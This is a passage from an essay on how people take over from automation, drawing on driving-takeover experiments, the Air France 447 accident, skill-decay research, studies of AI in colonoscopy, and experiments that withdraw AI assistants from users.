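Two experiments at Daimler distinguish more clearly between drivers' physical readiness and their understanding of the situation. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) gave 89 drivers a visual task and grouped them by how they divided their gaze between the task and the road. A broken-down vehicle then appeared 4.9 to 6.6 seconds ahead, with a line of cars blocking the next lane, so only braking would help. Drivers who had neglected the road got their hands and feet into position as quickly as the others, but they reacted later and more often wrongly.

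In a second study, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues had drivers write an email, read the news or watch a video, and compared them with a group that had nothing else to do. The distracted drivers put their hands back on the wheel as fast as the others and began to steer or brake almost as quickly, but they then drove less accurately. Those who had been reading or watching a video strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane.

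Nine centimetres is too little to cause a crash in a lane more than three metres wide, and the comparison group had only 11 of the 79 drivers. The pattern matters more than the distance. Drivers seem to grasp the wheel almost by reflex, which distraction barely slows, but working out what to do with it takes thought. Liang and colleagues call it "rush control" when the time budget runs out and drivers have to act before they have finished thinking.

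### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened.

The captain had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot was flying and the other was monitoring, at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. At 2:10:05, the airspeed readings no longer agreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust.

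The aircraft was in nearly level flight when the autopilot disconnected. In the BEA's simulation, an aircraft left alone at that moment would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. But the flight computers had also switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which changed how the aircraft responded to sideways movements of the stick and removed the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

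*The first minute.* The flying pilot took the controls at once, made large side-to-side corrections, and raised the nose to 11 degrees in about ten seconds. At 2:10:16 his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds", and began reading out messages from the central warning screen, none of which identified the airspeed as the problem. He noticed that they were climbing and told the flying pilot several times to descend. The nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

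The airspeed on the left-hand display became correct again after 29 seconds. The monitoring pilot then switched the flying pilot's display to a different data source, which accidentally kept a false speed on it for longer. At 2:10:50 the monitoring pilot started calling the captain, and one second later a continuous stall warning began.

The flying pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. Within about 15 seconds all the airspeed displays agreed, so the original fault had gone. The aircraft reached 38,000 feet, lost speed and began to fall. When the captain came into the cockpit at about 2:11:42, it was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. At almost the same moment the stall warning stopped because the computers had begun to reject the sensor readings as invalid. The aircraft was still stalled.

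In the third minute, both co-pilots said they had no valid displays. The flying pilot then pushed the nose down, which was the right action, but it appeared to make things worse because the stall warning came back when the readings became valid again.

At 2:13:32 the pilot flying said they were about to pass 10,000 feet. Both co-pilots then moved their sticks at the same time. The recordings end at 2:14:28. The BEA found no sign that anyone in the cockpit ever identified the stall.

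The crew missed two diagnoses. The first was unreliable airspeed. The procedure for it is to turn off the automatic guidance and set a pitch and thrust known to keep the aircraft level. Both co-pilots had practised this in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the flood of warning messages they now faced. They saw that the speeds were wrong but did not connect this with the procedure.

The second was the stall, which the displays made harder to recognize. The bars on the instrument panel that show pilots where to point the nose vanished and reappeared, and at times they indicated a climb. The crew would have turned them off had they followed the procedure. Another alarm, which signals that the plane has left its selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The BEA cites research showing that busy people may fail to register a rare alarm,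 especially one that conflicts with what they see. The flying pilot also seems to have feared that they were going too fast. He later said he had the impression that they "have speed", and he cut the engines to idle.

Startle explains part of this. The BEA attributes the violence of the flying pilot's first movements to surprise and emotional shock, made worse by his lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. But startle lasts for seconds, and he held the nose up for most of four minutes. The BEA finds this persistence much harder to explain. He may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level, or following the guidance bars, or trying to climb out of the cloud, as he had said he wanted to do before the autopilot disconnected. During that time, the crew turned a brief sensor fault into a different and far worse problem. The same happened with Grigorev's database, where the serious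 damage came after he had taken over.

An expert called in once a takeover is going badly may arrive too late to help, as the captain's return shows. He was the most senior pilot aboard, but he had missed the 97 seconds of events that explained the situation. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. The BEA thinks he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, and there was no time.

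### Crews that recovered

A single accident can't show how often such handovers fail. The BEA also examined 13 other flights on which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. On all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The false readings lasted up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds continuously.

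These crews did not understand the situation especially well. Four of them failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the records show none of them carrying out the official procedure. Crews in such incidents often thought the stall warnings they heard were false. These crews recovered because they focused on the flight path first, kept the aircraft at about its cruising attitude or descended, and waited for the readings to return. A person can survive a takeover with a poor diagnosis if the situation is nearly stable and they leave it that way.

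In a 2003 incident that came closer to disaster, the probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose firmly down. Their altitude changed by less than 600 feet. Their first reaction resembled that of the Air France 447 crew, but their response to the stall warning differed. The similarity supports the BEA's view that startle was not unique to the Air France crew.

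Thirteen recoveries are reassuring only up to a point. If one crew in five lost control in these conditions, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 13 successes in a row:

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

The BEA also had to leave out some known events because it had too little information about them, and it could not study unreported ones. Accident records have the opposite bias. Investigators spend years on a takeover that kills people, while a crew that flies level for a minute and switches the autopilot back on may produce a short report or none. People who judge from famous accidents will therefore underestimate how well humans take over.

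The most celebrated recovery is Qantas Flight 32. On 4 November 2010, an engine of an Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Debris cut through wiring, fuel and hydraulic lines, and the crew received far more warning messages than the crew of Air France 447. They held their altitude, stayed within reach of the airport and worked through the messages for about 50 minutes. Before landing, they checked that the damaged aircraft would still respond at low speed. They landed nearly two hours after take-off, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

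It is unfair to the Air France 447 crew to present the two flights as a contrast between a bad crew and a good one, as people often do. The Qantas crew had good airspeed readings and a working autopilot, and they could hold the situation steady while they thought. They also had five pilots in the cockpit, because two senior captains were aboard to conduct checks. Air France 447 had two pilots in the cockpit and went from autopilot disconnection to continuous stall warning in 46 seconds. Skill surely mattered on Qantas Flight 32, but so did having more than an hour to use it.

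### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If passive monitoring causes the problem, more automation should make failures harder to handle. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested this by combining 18 experiments. It ranked automation as higher the later the stage of work it took over and the more of each stage it did. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action.

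More automation improved routine performance and, less strongly, reduced workload, but it also lowered situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. Most AI agents go further, since they also carry out the actions they choose.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, doubt that this trade-off holds in complex workplaces. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that the predicted pattern did not appear among licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant. In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, they agree with him that models of how one person processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that a better account would include teamwork and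 trust.

The objection has merit, because a volunteer who learned a task that morning and works alone at a screen differs from a licensed crew with procedures, alarms, colleagues and years of training. The crew can divide the work and often has minutes to think. But failing to find an effect in a control room is weaker evidence than it may seem. Few licensed crews are available for such experiments, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. Training and staffing might also offset the harm from automation, in which case the harm would return if an employer cut both.

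The two sides may therefore be describing different fallback operators. Onnasch and colleagues' result is the better guide for one person who watches an automated process and suddenly has to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning's applies to organisations willing to maintain something like a control-room crew. Endsley and Kaber's experiment is a reason for caution about both, because it found that awareness and recovery did not rise and fall together, which a single scale of "more" or "less" automation does not show.

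### Keeping the operator informed

The simplest remedy is intermediate automation, which leaves people part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris's results support it, as does the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found, which suggests letting the machine analyse while a person chooses. But someone then has to be present for every choice, which defeats much of the purpose of automation.

Keeping a person formally responsible, for example by requiring their approval, also does not reliably make them think or keep them involved. Grigorev's agent needed his approval before it destroyed the database, and he gave it. In partially automated cars, the driver is supposed to stay engaged but has little to do. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, describes earlier findings as mixed. Some researchers saw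 drivers look away from the road much more often when the system was on, and others did not.

Another approach, adaptive automation, moves a task back and forth between person and machine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation did two tasks by hand while watching an automated system that monitored the engines. They were poor at spotting its failures for the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they caught significantly more of its failures. This worked whether everyone in a group got the manual period or only those who had been monitoring badly.

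The result is encouraging because the dose was small and the benefit outlasted it. But participants only had to notice a failure, which is the first stage of a takeover, and the experiment could not show whether the benefit would last for weeks. There is some evidence from driving as well. In a simulator study with 88 people, drivers who had already taken over four times in undemanding conditions handled a critical takeover better than those whom the car had driven throughout, though the gains were small to medium.

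Drivers in Merat and colleagues' study also did better with regular handovers, but the researchers doubt this is practical in a car. If steering takes 35 to 40 seconds to settle, as they found, a driver who gets the car back for one minute in every seven spends more than half of that minute unsettled. Each return to manual control is also a takeover, with its own risk. Their other system withdrew the automation when drivers looked away, and by the third time this happened, about half of the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. This enforces attention effectively but removes the main attraction of Level 3.

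Manual periods suit work that has natural stopping points and in which a clumsy first minute does little harm. For example, an engineer can take over every tenth routine repair from an AI agent without endangering anyone. Regular practice also maintains skill, but a well-practiced operator may still not know what the machine did before the handover.

Displays that show the state of the process could shorten orientation without giving the operator more work. Vu and colleagues describe a study of a nuclear plant in which operators supervised automation better when they could see which parts of it were running, how those parts worked and how they affected one another. Ballas and colleagues (1992) studied how pilots resumed a task in a simulated cockpit when they got it back only from time to time. Pilots resumed more smoothly when they could act directly on the objects on the screen, though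 this sometimes disturbed another task they were doing by hand.

Air France 447 shows what such displays need to include. The warning screen listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but left the crew to infer the cause. No instrument showed the angle at which the air was meeting the wings, the one number that would have identified the stall directly. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring such an instrument. More information alone would not have helped, since the crew already had more messages than they could use. A useful display shows the operator taking over what has failed, what still works, what the automation was doing and where the situation is heading. Lu's viewers needed 20 seconds or more to judge the speeds of other cars, which a car's sensors already measure and its display could show.

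Some recent work tries to fit the handover to the person. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) proposes cars that monitor the driver's gaze, other signs of mental state, and the surroundings, then adjust where and how early a warning appears. A well-placed warning will help perception by reaching a distracted driver sooner, but it will do less for comprehension. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but Endsley and Kiris's participants had also seen the relevant facts and still needed longer to decide what to do about them.

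## How professionals lose skills they no longer practise

An operator who knows what has gone wrong still needs the skill to fix it, and Bainbridge predicted that this skill would fade once a machine did the routine work. Experiments leave little doubt that people who stop practising altogether get worse. It is harder to establish whether professionals lose skill while they keep working alongside automation, and a much-discussed study of doctors using AI may have measured something other than skill loss.

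### How researchers measure the loss

People learn a task, researchers test them at the end of training, and after weeks or months without practice they take the test again. To compare results from different tasks, researchers divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores differ from one another:

d = (average after the gap − average at the end of training) / standard deviation

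If d is −1, a person who ranked 50th out of 100 when training ended now performs like the person who ranked 84th.

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 such results from 53 articles in what became the standard meta-analysis of skill decay. Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023) lists their effect sizes for 178 of the results.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Change in skill (d) |
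|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Each row combines different people and different tasks, so these numbers don't show how one person forgets. If they did, they would imply that people recover half of a lost skill between the second week and the third month without practice, which nobody does. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less. Tatel also quotes −1.40 for gaps of more than a year, but neither figure for gaps that long is precise, because there are only three results.

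How much people lose depends heavily on the type of skill. Arthur and colleagues found much larger losses on tests of accuracy (−1.02) than on tests of speed (−0.33), and larger losses on mental tasks than on physical ones. Their studies included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. Tatel repeated the analysis for studies from the same period but included only skills that involve movement, and the loss of accuracy in the first week fell from about one standard deviation to 0.13. A later meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also links greater mental demands to greater decay.

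Tatel's own analysis draws on several hundred reports, many of them from medicine and with gaps of months or years. For accuracy in skills that involve movement, the best-fitting line is roughly:

d ≈ −0.25 − 0.08 × months without practice

By this estimate, skill falls by about 1.2 standard deviations after a year without practice. In the published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people had lost half the accuracy they gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed they gained after about 13 months.

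An employer could not use this line to predict how a particular skill will fade, because the length of the gap explains only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy and 5% for speed. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, skill in managing a patient's airway declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters holds up for more than a year. The review notes that most such studies follow novices or recent graduates. A veteran with 20 years of practice may forget more slowly, but these data can't show by how much.

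There is good evidence, at least for novices, that lack of practice itself causes the decline. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, researchers trained people to stitch with keyhole instruments and randomly assigned them to keep practising or to stop. Both groups finished training with a median of 1.3 errors. Six months later, the median was still 1.3 for those who had kept practising but 3.8 for those who had stopped. The idle group's median time for the task rose from 196 to 309 seconds, while the practising group's fell from 218 to 189.

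### What airline pilots forget

An early experiment with pilots suggested that skills within a single job can fade at different rates. In the experiment, published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still scanned the instruments and handled the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

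Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation now does much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how this affects pilots' skills. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, flew a simulator at NASA with different amounts of automation. All had learned to fly without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer, but only two ever practised with both switched off.

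The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. While approaching the airport area, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, and 15% when they flew by hand using basic instruments. Large altitude errors rose from 2% to 10% of assignments. These differences could be due to chance, since each percentage is based on 48 assignments.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows it, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. All but one could tune a beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Their misses in the hand-flying test had averaged under 1,000 feet. An error of more than 4,000 feet suggests the pilot has lost track of what the flight requires next.

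Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that announces instrument faults and introduced three faults that pilots had to find on their own. One fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. The researchers saw more frequent and more serious problems in navigation and fault-finding than in hand-flying. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to form and update a mental picture of the aircraft's position and route, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

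Pilots could in principle maintain this ability while supervising the automation if they worked out each step for themselves as the computer took it. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. The experiment had 16 volunteers and no test from earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much ability any of them had lost.

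Other researchers have found that hand-flying skills also decline without practice. In simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), how well airline pilots handled the aircraft was related to how much they had flown recently. Ebbatson had earlier found that flying in the few weeks before a test mattered more than total career hours.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at the same airline. The captains averaged 15,020 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, while the first officers averaged 3,374 hours and 16.6 landings. The airline scheduled pilots for the test instead of asking for volunteers, so that the sample would not be made up of confident pilots. Each pilot came back from a rest break 25 minutes before landing,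 and the autopilot then failed.

Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the error limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licence, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains' typical deviation from the runway's centre line was two and a half times as large as the first officers'. But the captains were 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. The first officers' latest simulator sessions had also included manual flying, while the captains' had concentrated on command decisions. This comparison alone can't show which difference led to the captains' larger errors.

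A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), removes some of the doubt. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets, which separated the effect of rank from that of the flying schedule. Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul best predicted how accurately they flew a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Pilots are not assigned to fleets at random, so the result is still a correlation, but it is what one would expect if infrequent practice erodes the skill.

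These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, because Casner's team counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck's teams measured much smaller deviations. Pilots who rarely fly by hand seem to become less precise, but most can still land the aircraft. Even among the long-haul captains, 20 of 27 stayed within the licensing limits.

The weakness in thinking is more worrying for takeovers. Automation tracks the situation, detects faults and suggests what to do, so operators have little need to do these things themselves until it fails, and then they have to do them first. The Air France 447 crew could move the controls, but they needed to recognise unreliable airspeed before the standard pitch and thrust settings could help them. An employer who tests only whether staff can carry out a known procedure may therefore overrate them,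 because an engineer could remember every command for restarting a database and still be unable to work out which one has failed.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Colonoscopy gives researchers an unusually clear measure of how well professionals work with and without AI. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspected growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

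In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

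The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Before their centres introduced the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The detection rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

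The harm to patients is less clear. The average number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Doctors found six cancers before the change and eight afterwards. The decline, whatever its cause, seems to have mainly affected the detection of smaller or less dangerous growths.

### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

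Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. This freed capacity for the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

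When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI arrived, compared with 30% lower without the adjustment. But they did not know why 37% of the patients were having the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the researchers did not record how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

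Results from the days when the AI was on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, which is also less than the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. In randomised trials, AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points on average. The lower detection on both kinds of day could mean that the patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it.

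The fall was also much larger among the women. The five women doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. It is hard to see why AI would affect women so much more. Their rate may have fallen because it was unusually high to start with, and unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the two centres with the highest initial rates and the largest falls.

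If the decline did come from the doctors, lost skill is the less likely reason, because they kept practising: they still did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period. Novices who stop practising movement skills entirely lose about 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy a month, and a veteran who keeps practising should lose much less than such novices would over three months.

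Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. This explanation is plausible, but nobody recorded effort or eye movements at the Polish centres.

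The distinction matters for a takeover because someone who has stopped looking carefully might start again once told that the machine is unavailable for good, whereas someone who has forgotten how to recognise a growth needs retraining. But the Polish doctors could see that the AI was off, because it put no marks on the screen. If the fall was due to less effort, knowing this did not restore that effort.

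### Japan and Norway

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in adenoma detection. From January 2021 to December 2023, one hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then paired patients with similar characteristics, leaving 2,356 examined with AI and 2,356 without. They tracked detection with a running total that shows whether doctors are finding adenomas faster or slower than expected.

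In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over the three years. Those who started with a lower rate did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal.

It is only partly reassuring, because three years of added experience could have hidden a small loss of skill caused by AI, and the hospital had no comparable group of doctors who never used AI. A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than tiny adenomas, so the difference could also mean that the two groups of patients were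 less well matched than they seemed.

The closest thing to a replication came from Norway in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

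The six experienced doctors found a polyp in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after giving it up. The rates for the seven less experienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after giving up AI differed detectably from its rate before using it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

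| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days when it was off, within months of its arrival | In rooms that had none, over three years | After they had given it up |
| What researchers compared | Rates before and after AI arrived | The trend over time | Rates before and after a period with AI |
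| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | 28.3% and then 27.2% for experienced doctors; 31.9% and then 36.3% for others |
| Main weakness | Patients changed when screening stopped | Growing experience could hide a loss | A temporary loss could have passed |

Pedersen and colleagues think their result and the Polish one could both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary drop in effort would show up in Poland but might have passed in Norway. There are other possible reasons for the difference. The Norwegian measure excludes small polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors became worse at finding. AI had also not improved the experienced Norwegians' detection, which suggests they hardly relied on it and had little to lose when they stopped using it.

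*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it, but the study followed only six people.

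On this evidence, it is too early to say that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skill. The Polish result is a serious warning, since a fall of that size could appear within three months in people with decades of practice. But its explanation is uncertain, and the two later studies found no decline. Gan and Gan (2026) reach a similar judgement about medicine and aviation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They conclude that unaided performance is weaker under routine automation, but that none of the evidence isolates the reason. A better experiment would randomly assign doctors, as well as patients, to work with or without AI and test all the doctors unaided at intervals. Experiments with chatbots and coding assistants have come closer to this design.

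### How quickly skill returns

People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes a 1906 experiment in which the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained himself over 11 days. Swift and other early researchers often served as their own subjects. When they resumed practice, they usually performed worse than when they had stopped, but they got back to that level in less time than it had first taken them.

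Modern trainees also keep much of what they learn. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (2026), novices retested after a year had kept 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors. The keyhole surgery trainees who stopped practising for six months took about half as long to stitch as they had before training, but were much slower than those who had continued.

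Fast relearning can make fallback operators look more capable than they are. Tatel warns that if a retest consists of many attempts, people relearn the task during the test, so their average score understates how much skill they had lost. In a crisis, a fallback operator's first attempt may determine the outcome. An engineer with hours to spare can recover some skill by first trying the repair on a copy of the database, but a pilot whose airspeed readings fail has no chance to rehearse.

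The pilot studies do not report how long pilots take to regain the ability to navigate or find faults without automation. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's study had simulator sessions four times a year, and a quarter of them still flew outside the licensing limits.

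## How people perform when an AI assistant is taken away

Unlike the colonoscopy researchers, those who study chatbots and coding assistants can give an AI to randomly chosen people, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with that of people who never had it. In most of these experiments, the people who had the AI do worse.

People can score lower without the AI for three reasons. They may have lost a skill they once had, they may never have learned it because the AI did the work that would have taught them, or they may have the skill but not try as hard. Each reason creates a different problem for a fallback operator, and the experiments measure the drop in performance better than they identify its cause.

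### Removing the AI without warning

The closest tests of suddenly losing an AI assistant are three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had a chatbot in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. It already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on the answers and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

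| Experiment | People analysed (AI / no AI) | Final problems solved (AI / no AI) | Final problems skipped (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7%* |
| 3. Reading | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

*This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.24).*

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. This check and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

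A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the two groups started out alike, about 44 people stayed in the AI group who would have been dropped from the control group. Suppose that none of them could solve any of the final problems, and that the other 141 did as well as the controls:

(141 / 185) × 74% ≈ 56%

That is almost exactly the observed result, even if the AI did no harm. The assumption is extreme, since one of the final problems was a simple division, but the first experiment is still weak evidence on its own.

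The second experiment fixed the problem by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the chatbot appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and later removed it, so that both groups lost a source of help. It excluded similar shares of each group (11.7% and 12.9%), and the gap shrank to 6 points. This is the better estimate for fractions, and the gap was similar among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%).

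Some of this gap is probably due to missed practice. The control group had just worked through 11 problems by hand, and one of the three final problems exactly repeated one of those 11.

The loss was concentrated among people who had used the chatbot to get answers. They made up 61% of the AI group, solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. The few who had not used the chatbot solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, which suggests that more able people chose not to use it. Those who used it to get answers may therefore have been less able to begin with, although the groups had similar scores on the easy fractions.

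Random assignment allows a rough correction. If the chatbot did not harm the other two groups' performance, the answer-seekers would have needed to solve about 75% of the problems for the whole AI group to match the controls. On that assumption, asking for answers lowered their solve rate by about 10 percentage points.

In the third experiment, people answered five reading-comprehension questions with or without the chatbot, and then three more alone. This is the best evidence that people who had used the chatbot tried less hard, because people don't lose reading skills in ten minutes and learn very little from five questions. The AI group skipped more questions (answers given within five seconds counted as skipped, since that is too little time to read the texts). The extra skipping accounts for roughly half of the 13-point gap between the groups, if the AI group would otherwise have done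 as well on those questions as the controls.

### Programmers who never learned the library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's research programme in which 52 programmers had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them knew Python, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

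The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged about 67%. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it. Everyone who had AI finished both tasks, but four people without it did not.

The gap between programmers who worked with AI and those who worked without it was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a fallback operator is likely to need first. Those without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out each error themselves. Shen and Tamkin think working through these errors taught them to debug.

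The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
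| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

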